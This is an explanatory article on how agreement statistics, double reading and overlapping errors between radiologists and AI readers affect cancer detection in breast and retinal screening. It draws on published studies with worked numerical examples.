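English readers agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screen and 97.2% at later screens, when they had earlier images for comparison. Kappa was 0.62 for both. Readers recalled more than twice as many women at first screens, and kappa depends on how common recall is as well as how often readers agree.

At later screens, the readers recalled 3.9% and 3.6% of women. If they had picked those women at random, they would still have agreed on 92.8% of women, nearly always by both calling the woman normal. That leaves only 7.2 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa a lot. In an extreme case, two readers each flag 100 of 10,000 women and never flag the same one. They agree on 98% of women, but kappa is −0.01. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* analyzes similar tables with high agreement and a low or negative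 kappa.

*Interobserver variability* recommends percentage agreement and two adjusted versions of it instead. One of them, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the percentage agreement, minus 1, so it ranks pairs in the same order as percentage agreement does. These measures fix the distortion that the article describes, but they mostly reflect the many easy normal cases. They also reverse the comparison between groups. Kappa is higher for women with cancer than for those without, but percentage agreement is lower, and Q is the same for both. Whether readers appear to agree more about one group therefore depends on the measure used.

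*Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* used separate figures for positive and negative agreement because disease was rare among its patients. In the English data, when one reader recalled a case, the other also recalled it 63% of the time on average, while the figure for normal opinions was 98.6%. Reporting the two figures separately stops the normal cases from hiding how often readers differ about recalls, but it doesn't show which reader was right.

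### What a disagreement signifies

If readers can only recall or clear, exactly one of them is wrong when they disagree, and they are either both right or both wrong when they agree. Where a service arbitrates only disagreements, the discordance rate is also the share of cases that go to arbitration. In the English data, about one in 16 of the women the readers disagreed about had cancer, compared with one in 121 of those both readers cleared. Arbitrating disagreements is therefore an efficient way to look for cancer, even though most of the cancers that at least one reader missed were in women both readers had cleared.

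Two pairs of readers can disagree equally often but differ greatly in how many cancers both readers miss. In an invented example, a service screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and tests two human readers with the same AI. The AI misses 12 cancers and flags 596 healthy women. Each human misses 15 cancers and flags 397 healthy women.

| Opinions | AI with reader A | AI with reader B |
|---|---|---|
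| Both recall | 155 (36) | 155 (42) |
| Only the AI recalls | 489 (12) | 489 (6) |
| Only the human recalls | 287 (9) | 287 (3) |
| Neither recalls | 9,069 (3) | 9,069 (9) |

Discordance is 7.8% and kappa is 0.25 for both pairs, and the two human readers have identical sensitivity and specificity. But reader A can rescue nine of the AI's 12 missed cancers, while reader B can rescue only three. No statistic based on the opinions alone can reveal this difference, because the totals match in every row. They match because reader A shares six fewer detected cancers with the AI than reader B does, but six more false alarms.

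Discordance among women with cancer does reveal the difference, provided the service also knows how many cancers each reader missed:

$$\text{shared misses} = \frac{\text{misses by the AI} + \text{misses by the human} - \text{disagreements}}{2}$$

This gives (12 + 15 − 21)/2 = 3 shared misses for reader A and (12 + 15 − 9)/2 = 9 for reader B. For given miss rates, more disagreement about cancers means fewer shared misses. A service that chooses the AI that agrees most with its own readers could therefore get the one that finds the fewest of the cancers they miss.

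The AI's operating point also affects discordance. The share of women about whom two readers disagree is at least the difference between their recall rates. At one London service, Kelly and colleagues' AI at first flagged 11.3% of women, while the human readers recalled 3.8%. Even if the AI had flagged every woman the humans recalled, the two would have disagreed about 7.5% of women.

Changing the threshold for flagging a case also changes the error correlation. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, therefore model the correlation between the two readers' underlying scores, which does not depend on a threshold. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between yes-or-no opinions is 0.33 when each reader flags half the cases, but only 0.20 when each flags 5%. An AI can therefore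 appear to share fewer errors with a human just because someone has changed its threshold.

Mastrianni and colleagues treat correlations among diseased and healthy cases separately, and their results support the earlier contrast between vetoing and rescuing. An AI that can clear cases without a human read works best when the AI and human scores correlate strongly among diseased cases and weakly among healthy ones. The reverse holds for an AI that can recall cases on its own.

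A doctor can still learn something about a particular case when the radiologist and the AI disagree. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied 194 suspicious mammograms from one Korean clinic, all with tissue results. The radiologist had rated 76 as low suspicion, and 22% of these were malignant. Among the 16 of them that the AI scored at 35 or more out of 100, 44% were malignant. The radiologist had found the other 118 more suspicious, and 60% of these were malignant. Among the 41 of them that the AI scored below 35, 20% were malignant, so anyone who followed the AI in dismissing those 41 would have missed eight cancers. The sample is small and includes only lesions that had already worried the radiologist, so it contains no cancers that both readers missed.

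### Discordance in three eye diseases

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared disagreement between specialists with disagreement between a specialist and an AI. Three specialists separately labelled 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. They looked for age-related macular degeneration (which damages central vision), diabetic retinopathy (which affects the retina's blood vessels) and blocked retinal veins. The developers had set the AI's operating points in advance to catch 99% of cases of each disease.

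| Disease | Two specialists disagree | AI and specialist disagree | Sensitivity of AI alone | Specificity of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 5.7–10.3% | 6.8–11.2% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.9–1.7% | 1.8–2.3% | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| Blocked retinal vein | 0.2–0.3% | 7.3% | 99.4% | 92.5% |

For blocked veins, specialists almost never disagreed with each other, but they disagreed with the AI about one image in 14. Nearly all of these disagreements were over healthy images. The AI's operating point was cautious, so it flagged 492 healthy images and missed only two of the 329 diseased ones.

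Macular degeneration shows the opposite problem. The AI missed 67 of the 949 diseased images, but the discordance rate alone would not raise concern, because specialists disagreed with the AI about as often as with each other. Baek and colleagues simulated arbitration by using another specialist's original label to settle each disagreement, so arbitration corrected a miss only when both specialists had seen the disease. Depending on the pair, it corrected between 2 and 20 misses. In at least 47 of the 67, one or both specialists had also missed the disease.

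For macular degeneration, two of the three pairs of specialists lowered sensitivity compared with the AI alone, to 91.6% and 84.2%, while the third raised it to 95.0%. The pair with the lowest sensitivity included a specialist who flagged only 7.8% of images, although 14.2% showed the disease. That pair cut the AI's false alarms from 358 to about 20 but missed 83 more diseased images than the AI alone. For diabetic retinopathy, specialists raised sensitivity by about three or four percentage points and removed most of the AI's few false alarms.

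The operating point also affected the workload. For macular degeneration, raising the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5% increased disagreements from 4–7% of images to 10–17%. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the AI.

The reference standard may overstate the human readers' accuracy because it came from the same three specialists. They looked again at images on which they had disagreed, and a senior colleague decided any they could not resolve. If all three made the same mistake, their label became the reference and a correct answer from the AI counted as an error, so the study cannot detect errors that all the specialists shared. The team also left out images that the senior colleague could not classify, and readers may be most likely to make the same mistake on these.

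### Cancers that nobody recalls

Breast screening has a reference standard that does not depend on the readers' opinions, because most missed cancers are eventually diagnosed. The number of shared misses a study finds depends heavily on the length of follow-up. In the English data, screening found 2,819 cancers. A study that counted only those would find almost no shared misses, because a woman normally needs a recall from at least one reader to reach the assessment clinic.

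Another 641 cancers were diagnosed before the next screen. If a study counts these, the readers' shared misses could be at most 18.5% of cancers. Also counting the 2,117 found at the next screen raises the shared-miss rate to 44.2%, even though the readers and their opinions haven't changed.

The figure from the longest follow-up, 44.2%, overstates what better readers could have found, because some cancers found at the next screen will have been invisible or absent three years earlier. But about 11% of the women had no data from a next screen, and some of them may have had cancers that the study never counted. Reporting each group of cancers separately avoids having to choose a single follow-up period.

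Short follow-up also makes an AI that detects cancer early look less accurate. If the AI flags a woman whom two human readers clear, she has no biopsy, and a study that ends there records a false alarm. In Warren and colleagues' study, most of the cancers that the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed emerged only later. Without follow-up, the study would have counted those dismissals as correct, and the human veto would have looked safer and more useful than it was.

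A cancer found at follow-up does not prove that the AI detected it early, because the AI may have flagged something harmless elsewhere in the same breast.

### Agreement on the breast but not on the lesion

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, checked where readers placed their marks. They used 600 cases from the scheme that tests NHS mammogram readers, with results from 1,258 readers and Lunit's commercial AI. The cases included 328 cancers in 318 breasts. A reader got credit for a lesion only by marking it within an outline based on the biopsy and rating it suspicious enough for recall.

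The AI recalled 88.7% of breasts with cancer but correctly marked and recalled 87.5% of the cancers themselves. The average human reader's figure fell further, from 87.5% to 83.2%. Some recalls that count as correct when results are tallied by breast were therefore based on something other than the cancer.

In one breast, the AI's highest score was 47, well above its recall threshold of 10, but it marked the wrong area. More than a third of the human readers correctly marked the 8 mm cancer. In another breast, 91% of readers found a 17 mm cancer that the AI scored only 7. The AI recalled that breast because it gave 15 to an area behind the nipple, which few or no readers marked. A two-by-two table would record the AI and the readers who found these cancers as agreeing and correct. At the assessment clinic, the AI's mark could have led to a biopsy of the wrong place.

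The AI missed a cancer in only five of the breasts it was right to recall. These cases therefore have little effect on its overall counts, though the larger drop among humans suggests that they make this error more often. Taib and colleagues also identified 13 cancers that the AI failed to locate. The median human miss rate for these was 62.6%, compared with an average of 16.8% for all the cancers, so most of them were hard for people too. The test cases were deliberately difficult and came without earlier mammograms. Lunit funded the research, but Taib and colleagues report that the company had no part in producing the article.

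### A paired-error audit and its sample size

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure shared errors on their own patients before they adopt an AI. Doctors would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and a fixed version of the AI would receive the same information. The hospital would compare both answers with an agreed reference standard and sort each case into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the AI wrong, or both wrong. It would then repeat the audit with doctors using the AI.

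This is a proposal for language models that suggest diagnoses. Its example is the invented audit from the previous section, with shared errors on 1.5% of cases against an expected 0.71%. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the shared-error rate is 0.9% to 2.5%. The whole interval is above 0.71%, so the hospital could reasonably conclude that the errors overlap.

It is much harder to show that errors are independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, and treating the audit as too small if the confidence interval spans that limit. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. In 1,000 cases, chance would produce about seven shared errors, and the limit is between eight and nine. To be confident that the true rate is below the limit,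 the hospital would have to find no more than two shared errors.

Screening makes the problem worse because only women with cancer provide information about shared misses, and a sample of 1,000 women would include about six. Even a full year's screening of 10,000 women might not distinguish reader A from reader B in the earlier example. Their shared misses, 3 and 9 out of 60 cancers, have overlapping confidence intervals of 2% to 14% and 8% to 26%. Estimating a shared-miss rate of about 10% to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 cancers, or about 144,000 women at the same cancer rate, all with follow-up. A test set with extra cancers needs fewer women, but the error correlation depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, which may differ from the screening service's.

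Klein and colleagues found similar problems with error consistency. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. It was wider for readers who were nearly always right, and estimates for such readers tended to be too low when the sample was small. They also reanalysed published comparisons between people and image-recognition networks on everyday pictures. They confirmed the general gap between human and machine errors, but many of the differences between individual networks were not statistically significant. A service choosing between two AI products by how little their errors overlap with its readers' errors would face the same difficulty, and would have far fewer errors to count.

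## What a second human reader adds to a first

### How double reading began

In the 1940s, a team compared hundreds of chest X-ray readings by five experts to help the US Veterans Administration learn which type of film was best for finding tuberculosis. No type stood out, but the experts often disagreed. According to Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, the team's 1947 report and a 1949 follow-up by the radiologist Henry Garland showed that readers differed from each other in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. Highly experienced radiologists who reread the same films were no more consistent.

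In 1950, Garland's collaborator Yerushalmy tested dual reading, in which another person, or the same person on a later occasion, reads the film again without reference to the first result. It reduced errors, and Yerushalmy argued that a missed case cost more than the extra reading. Most later studies supported dual reading, but few services adopted it. Lysen suggests this was because it nearly doubled the work, radiologists didn't want cheaper, non-medical staff to interpret X-rays, and the experiments differed from everyday practice. Around 1960, researchers at Britain's National Coal Board, who were planning repeat readings of miners' films, noticed that doctors remembered doubtful films for months, so a second reading by the same doctor was not really independent.

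### One reader and two in breast screening

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, write that radiologists find 73% of breast cancers and that double reading with a consensus discussion raises this to 85%. They attribute both figures to *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort* (Salim, Dembrower and colleagues, 2020), a study of 418,041 Stockholm women and 110 radiologists. Its abstract gives 73% as the first reader's sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within 12 months, but has no figure for double reading. Jiang and colleagues also describe all 110 radiologists as high-volume readers, when only 24 were.

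Other figures from the same programme support the 85%. *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 4,723 women had cancer and that first readers flagged 3,514 of them, or 74%. The doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that the programme found 3.4 cancers per 1,000 in nearly the same set of 1.18 million examinations. That is about 4,015 cancers, or 85% of 4,723. Because the 3.4 is rounded, the share could be anywhere from 84% to 86%.

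In the same data, first readers flagged 41,969 examinations of women without cancer, but the programme recalled only about 23,100 such women after the second read and consensus. Compared with acting on the first reader's flags alone, the second read and consensus meeting together found about four more cancers and prevented about 160 false recalls per 10,000 examinations.

This comparison does not show what would happen if Stockholm dropped its second reader. A radiologist who knew that nobody else would check the images might flag different women. The 73% also depends on having a second reader, because a cancer that only the second reader catches counts as a miss for the first. Without that second read, some of those cancers would have been found more than a year later. A study with 12 months of follow-up would not have counted them, so single reading would have looked more sensitive than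 it was.

Gommers also gives figures for England and Norway, which make it possible to separate the second read from the arbitration that follows it.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader flags | 36.3 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| At least one of two readers flags | 47.8 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| Service recalls after arbitration | 23.0 | 41.5 | 34.2 |
| Cancers one reader flags | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
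| Cancers at least one of two readers flags | 3.4 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Cancers service finds after arbitration | 3.4 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

(The after-arbitration figures cover all examinations. The others cover only pairs of readers who worked together often, so small differences between rows may not mean much.)

The second read by itself adds 0.3 to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations and between 11 and 28 more flagged examinations. Arbitration then clears so many women that recalls end up below what one reader would have flagged, with almost no change in the number of cancers. Similarly, a study led by Nuala Healy of Cambridge University Hospitals found that consensus review lowered recall rates without affecting cancer detection, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*

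After arbitration, Sweden recalled 37% fewer women than a single reader flagged and Norway 30% fewer, but England only 14% fewer. Swedish and Norwegian consensus meetings review every flagged examination, while most English centres arbitrate only disagreements. Gommers suggests that English readers flag more cautiously because they know a second flag leads straight to recall, whereas Norwegian readers know a meeting will follow. A Norwegian reader working alone would probably recall fewer than 4.9% of women, so part of the apparent reduction comes from readers who flag freely because someone else will check.

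Longer follow-up makes the gain in sensitivity look smaller. In Stockholm, another 1.8 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between a clear screen and the next one. If those cancers count as misses, the programme's sensitivity is about 65% and an average reader's about 60%, a gap of five percentage points instead of eleven.

### Double reading outside breast screening

Evidence from other kinds of imaging is thinner. Lysen cites a 2018 review that found double reading beneficial in radiology generally but warned that services must weigh the benefit against "the considerable number of working hours" it takes. A second opinion can change a result only when the readers disagree, and for some diseases they hardly ever do. In the Seoul eye study by Baek and colleagues, for example, a second specialist could have changed very few results for blocked retinal veins but far more for macular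 degeneration.

Spine imaging has more room for improvement. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* tested pooling independent ratings of lower-back X-rays and MRI scans. Sensitivity and specificity both rose as the number of ratings increased, but the experiment doesn't show how often a routine second read would change a patient's care.

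### Pooling the opinions of many readers

Screening programmes usually have only two people read each image, so researchers cannot tell what a different pair or a larger group would have decided. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by using mammograms that about a hundred radiologists had each read separately. They assembled hypothetical groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined each group's opinions by rule, without discussion.

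Under the majority rule, the group recalls a woman if more than half its members would. A quorum rule replaces one half with some other fraction, and a weighted quorum lets some members' votes count for more. According to the abstract that The Living Library reproduces, groups using any of the three rules recalled more of the women with cancer than single radiologists did, and fewer of those without. The benefit of adding readers levelled off at about eight, according to DocCheck's *Brustkrebsdiagnostik*.

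A single reader can usually find more cancers only by accepting more false alarms. Voting can improve both figures because it cancels errors that only a few people make. If each reader is right with probability $p$ and the readers err independently, a majority of three is right with probability:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If their errors were independent, three readers who each find 75% of cancers and clear 90% of healthy women would find 84% and clear 97% by majority vote. Real readers gain less because they make some of the same errors, as in the earlier example of hard and easy cancers.

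Pooling decisions also makes results depend less on who reads the images. Among Stockholm's high-volume readers, average sensitivity was 63% in the lowest quarter and 84% in the highest, according to Salim and colleagues. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that combining five experts' decisions reduced the variation in sensitivity by 52% for breast cancer and 54% for skin cancer. Two readers would reduce it less than five, but a woman whose first reader is one of the weaker ones still benefits from a second.

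### Why similar accuracy helps

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, studied when a group of doctors diagnoses more accurately than its best member. They used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. Groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When accuracy differed too much, the best doctor alone did better. This held for groups of different sizes and whether the best doctor was more or less accurate, and the spine study found the same pattern.

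A vote helps when it corrects the best reader more often than it overrules a correct opinion. Suppose the best of three readers misses 20% of cancers, and all three err independently. (These figures are invented.)

| Miss rate of each of the other two | Best reader's misses that the vote corrects | Best reader's detections that the vote overrules | Miss rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8% of cancers | 3.2% of cancers | 10.4% |
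| 33.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| 45% | 6.1% | 16.2% | 30.2% |

When three readers vote, the two weaker ones can be noticeably worse than the best reader and still help. But if each of them misses more than a third of cancers, the vote does worse than the best reader alone.

Two readers can't produce a majority when they disagree, so the result depends on the arbiter. Let $A$ be the share of cancers that only the better reader flags and $H$ the share that only the weaker one flags. If arbitration keeps the same fraction $c$ of both, the earlier condition for the pair to beat its better member becomes:

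$$c > \frac{A}{A+H}$$

When two readers are equally good, $A$ and $H$ are equal, and arbitration has to keep more than half of the cancers that only one reader flagged. If the better reader flagged twice as many of these cancers as the other, arbitration has to keep more than two-thirds. Arbitration therefore has more room for mistakes when the readers are similarly accurate.

In practice, it is hard to know how accurate each doctor is. The spine study recommends combining opinions when nobody knows this, because the group at least does better than its average member.

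### Choosing who reads with whom

Screening services usually pair readers by availability, although some try to match experienced readers with inexperienced ones, or readers who recall many patients with readers who recall few. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, recommends accuracy as a key criterion for forming groups, including pairs who read mammograms.

In an earlier study that Gommers describes, Brennan and colleagues took 12 radiologists who had read the same test set and tried all 10,395 ways of dividing them into six pairs. The best divisions did better than single reading, while the worst showed no significant gain in sensitivity. But the best divisions were identified only after the results were known, so their advantage was partly luck, and the study gave no rule for choosing pairs in advance.

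Gommers and colleagues looked for a rule for pairing readers in 3.59 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. They classed each reader as high or low for the number of examinations flagged and for the number of cancers found. They then compared pairs of similar readers and pairs of opposite readers with random pairing. An examination counted as flagged if either reader flagged it. None of the six pairing strategies differed significantly from random pairing.

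One reason is that a service has to use all its readers. Pairing two excellent readers leaves weaker ones to read with each other, and the results average out. The study could also have missed a modest effect. English pairs who differed on both measures flagged 9.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 9.1 under random pairing, but the confidence interval around the 9.4 was wide, from 6.7 to 12.2.

To get more precise answers, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, built a statistical model of the readers. For reader $j$ and examination $k$, the probability $a_{jk}$ of a flag is:

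$$a_{jk} = \frac{e^{\,r_j + C_k}}{1+e^{\,r_j + C_k}}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reader's general readiness to flag and $C_k$ is how suspicious the examination looks. The team estimated separate values for women with and without cancer, using each reader's record and how often actual pairs had disagreed. They then simulated 365 screening days for each country. On each day, 16 readers formed eight pairs and read 4,000 examinations.

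Pairing readers with similar false-positive rates worked best, reducing the number of healthy women flagged by at least one reader by 5.2% in Sweden, 4.2% in England and 2.9% in Norway, or about 24 women per 10,000 examinations. Pairing readers with similar sensitivity lowered the pairs' sensitivity by two to four percentage points. Readers did not find significantly more cancers under any strategy than under random pairing.

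These results follow largely from the rule that either reader's flag counts. For one examination, the chance that at least one of readers 1 and 2 flags it is:

$$a_1 + a_2 - a_1a_2$$

Suppose two strict readers would each flag a certain ambiguous image 20% of the time and two lenient readers would each flag it 80% of the time. If each strict reader is paired with a lenient one, each pair flags the image 84% of the time. If the strict readers are paired together and the lenient ones are too, the pairs flag it 36% and 96% of the time, an average of 66%. Pairing similar readers lowers the average because they duplicate each other's flags, which means fewer false alarms among healthy patients but more missed cancers.

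This differs from what Kurvers and colleagues found because they tested whether a group beats its best member when the group's decision can overrule that member. In the pairing study, nobody could overrule a flag, so a pair could never be less sensitive than its better reader. Gommers and colleagues had no information about the arbiters and did not model arbitration. Arbiters would have cleared many of the healthy women anyway, so the effect on actual recalls could be smaller than 3% to 5%.

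Pairing readers by false-positive rate may also cause more cancers to be missed. In the Swedish simulation, it lowered sensitivity from 68.0% to 66.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but a drop of that size would mean about 85 more missed cancers, alongside 3,605 fewer false flags. In England and Norway, sensitivity barely changed.

The model also leaves out differences in which cancers readers find hard. Each examination has a single suspiciousness value, $C_k$, that applies to every reader, so a cancer that is hard for one is hard for all, and readers differ only in how readily they flag examinations. If one radiologist is good with calcifications and another with distorted tissue, as Gommers suggests may happen, the model cannot capture the benefit of combining their strengths. It also predicted disagreements about cancers less well than disagreements about healthy women,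 with correlations between predicted and observed rates of 0.53 to 0.73. The team attributes this to the small number of cancers per pair, though differences in what readers find hard could contribute.

Adding a second reader mattered far more than which reader was added. In the same simulations, random pairs of readers were 7 to 11 percentage points more sensitive than single readers before arbitration.

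### The conditions behind the gains

These findings come from groups of people, and the gains depend on conditions that an AI reader may or may not meet:

1. **Independent reads.** In the pooling studies, nobody knew what the others had decided. If a second reader tends to follow the first, or remembers the image from last time, the second opinion repeats some of the errors it could have corrected.

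2. **Similar accuracy.** A much weaker partner makes few useful corrections and disputes many correct opinions. The condition matters most when a vote or an arbiter can overrule the better reader. If every flag leads to recall, a weaker partner cannot reduce the number of cancers found, but can still add false recalls.

3. **Errors that vary between people and from day to day.** Garland's readers contradicted themselves in about 20% of cases, which helps explain why even a second look by the same person reduced errors in Yerushalmy's work. A cancer that everyone misses every time stays missed, however many people look.

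4. **An arbiter who treats both opinions alike.** If the arbiter always sides with the first reader, the service gets the first reader's results at more than twice the cost. The second reader adds cancers only if the arbiter is as willing to believe a finding that the second reader alone has flagged.

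## Which cases people and AI readers miss

A second radiologist helps partly because different people overlook different cancers. Several recent studies compare human and commercial AI readings of the same images, and their figures are enough to calculate how often a person could catch a cancer the AI missed.

### Cancers flagged by both, by one and by neither

In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran Lunit's AI on 249,402 Danish examinations that two radiologists had each read blind. They set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the first readers'. Of 2,033 cancers diagnosed at screening or in the two years after it, first readers flagged 1,291 and the AI flagged 1,292. The first readers and the AI disagreed on 23% of the cancers, or roughly 468, so both missed about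 508.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* gives all four counts for 454 cancers in South Korean women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Doctors there often add an ultrasound to these women's mammograms, and ultrasound and other tests revealed the 211 cancers that radiologists had missed on the mammogram.

A third set of counts covers only interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) ran iCAD's AI on the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a screen that had found none. In the table, the AI "flags" a cancer if it gives a score of at least 50 out of 100, and the human readers flag it if they sent the woman to a consensus meeting at the time.

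| Cancers | Both flag | Only human | Only AI | Neither | Error correlation | AI's misses that humans flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish screening (Kühl and colleagues) | 1,057 | 234 | 234 | 508 | 0.50 | 32% |
| South Korean survivors (*Enhancing Early Detection*) | 205 | 38 | 66 | 145 | 0.54 | 21% |
| Swiss interval cancers (Subelack and colleagues) | 17 | 14 | 13 | 75 | 0.40 | 16% |

(The Danish counts are approximate because they depend on the rounded 23%.)

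Danish first readers flagged 32% of the cancers the AI missed, and the South Korean radiologists flagged 21%. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have flagged 64% and 54%. The Swiss correlation isn't comparable with the other two because that study leaves out every cancer the programme diagnosed at screening.

The Danish figures also allow a rough comparison between the AI and a human second reader. The arbiters' recall rate, sensitivity and positive predictive value imply that about 407 cancers reached arbitration. If nearly all were disagreements, the two radiologists both missed about 495 cancers, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.56. The second radiologist would then have flagged about 247 of the first reader's 742 misses, compared with 234 for the AI. So the AI shared about as many of the first reader's misses as the second radiologist did. The comparison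 is slightly biased against the AI because its flags could not lead to a biopsy.

A Dutch study of 42,236 mammograms suggests that a radiologist reading alongside AI adds many of the screen-detected cancers the AI misses, but few of those that emerge later. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI flagged 221 of the 291 cancers found at screening and, apparently, 61 of the 289 that emerged later. One radiologist and the AI together flagged 282 and 67. If both sets of figures come from the same operating point, the radiologist added 61 of the 70 screen-detected cancers that the AI missed, but only 6 of the 228 later ones. Some of this contrast follows from the definition, since a cancer normally counts as screen-detected only if human readers acted on it. On these figures, a study without follow-up would show the radiologist catching 87%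 of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 22% when all known cancers are counted.

### AI on mammograms that radiologists had cleared

Jiang and colleagues asked whether AI could find cancers that double reading had missed. They collected 729 cancers found at screening in Australian women after two radiologists had read each woman's previous screen as normal. Experienced radiologists who knew the diagnosis then reviewed the previous mammograms and judged that the original readers had missed a visible cancer in 188 women. (The article reports this as 24.82% of the cancers, but 188 of 729 is 25.8%.) Two research models, GMIC and GLAM, found 83.0% and 79.8% of the missed cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the others. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding GMIC to double reading might catch over 82% of the cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed.

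That would follow only if the models had read the previous mammograms. The article doesn't state which ones they read, but its results point strongly to the later ones, on which radiologists had found the cancer. In 386 of the women, the reviewing radiologists could see no cancer on the previous mammogram even though they knew the diagnosis. GMIC found 89% of these cancers, a higher share than it found of the visible ones that readers had missed. Software might detect a few cancers that experts can't see, but it is very unlikely to detect 89% of them.

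On that reading, the study shows that cancers people miss at one screening tend to be harder for AI to detect at the next, even after they have had time to grow. Small size doesn't fully explain this, because GMIC found 88% of cancers of 2 cm or less. The study doesn't test whether AI would have caught the missed cancers at the earlier screening.

AI systems that do read the earlier mammogram find far fewer cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that in Norwegian screening, the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores included 93% of the screen-detected cancers but only 38% of the interval cancers. At the much stricter Danish operating point, the AI flagged 23% of interval cancers and first readers flagged 7%. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* gives a figure of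 about 25% for the English services that Kelly and colleagues studied.

Many interval cancers are invisible or absent at the previous screen, so AI's results on the visible ones are more informative. Subelack and colleagues had three radiologists review the 119 Swiss mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the cancers were. They agreed that 37 of the 119 women should have had further tests. The AI gave a score of 50 or above to 19 of these 37 (51%) and to 11 of the other 82 (13%).

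Subelack and colleagues take those 11 as a sign that AI can detect cancers that people can't see, but they also report that 13% of women without breast cancer score 50 or above. The AI therefore flagged the invisible cancers no more often than it flags healthy women. The 19 visible cancers are better evidence, but the original readers had already sent 14 of them to a consensus meeting, so only five would have been new to it. Some of the women had further tests after the original screen, including biopsies, that missed the cancer. Another reader, human or AI, who raised the same suspicion might not have changed the outcome.

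A high score also doesn't prove that the AI found the cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* compared the AI's marks with the place where each of 46 interval cancers later appeared. The AI marked the right place in 16 and only the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* looked at women with earlier breast surgery or a clip left from a biopsy. The AI gave 10 of their 18 interval cancers a raised score but marked the cancer in only three. The Danish, Swiss and Norwegian figures are based on scores, without a check of locations, so they probably overstate how many interval cancers the AI could have helped anyone find.

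### Size and appearance of the missed cancers

A radiologist and an AI might each reliably find a kind of cancer that the other tends to miss. The study that looks most closely at this, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), is small. It used 1,829 mammograms, 421 of them with cancer. Between 3 and 14 radiologists had read each mammogram for earlier studies. The researchers called a cancer "AI-missed" if Lunit's AI scored it below 10 out of 100 and at least one radiologist would have recalled the woman. They called it "human-missed" if the AI scored it 10 or more and at least one radiologist would not have recalled her.

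A cancer could therefore count as "human-missed" even if five of six readers found it. The label doesn't mean that radiologists in general missed it. Because each of the 421 cancers had at least three readers who might miss it, the definition as written should have produced far more cases. The study found only 34 discrepant cases of both kinds, so the team presumably applied a stricter rule that the article doesn't describe.

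After exclusions, 15 AI-missed cancers (median size 9 mm) and 11 human-missed cancers (median size 21 mm) remained. The reported p-value of 0.0014 appears to come from treating two views of the same cancer as separate measurements, which would make the size difference look more certain than it is. A bigger problem is that 10 of the 11 human-missed cancers came from one centre, in Padua, so something about that centre's cases or readers could account for the whole difference. The sample is useful for deciding what to look for in larger studies, but not for estimating how often either kind of miss happens.

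The Danish study is large enough to check the result on size, and its figures appear to agree, although they use tumour size at diagnosis rather than on the mammogram. First readers flagged 69% of invasive cancers of up to 10 mm and the AI flagged 62%. For those of 21 to 50 mm, first readers flagged 46% and the AI 57%. The AI flagged three times as many interval cancers as first readers did, and according to Kühl and colleagues, its advantage on the larger cancers held only among interval cancers. An interval cancer may have grown for up to two years since the mammogram, so one recorded as 30 mm could have been small on the image.

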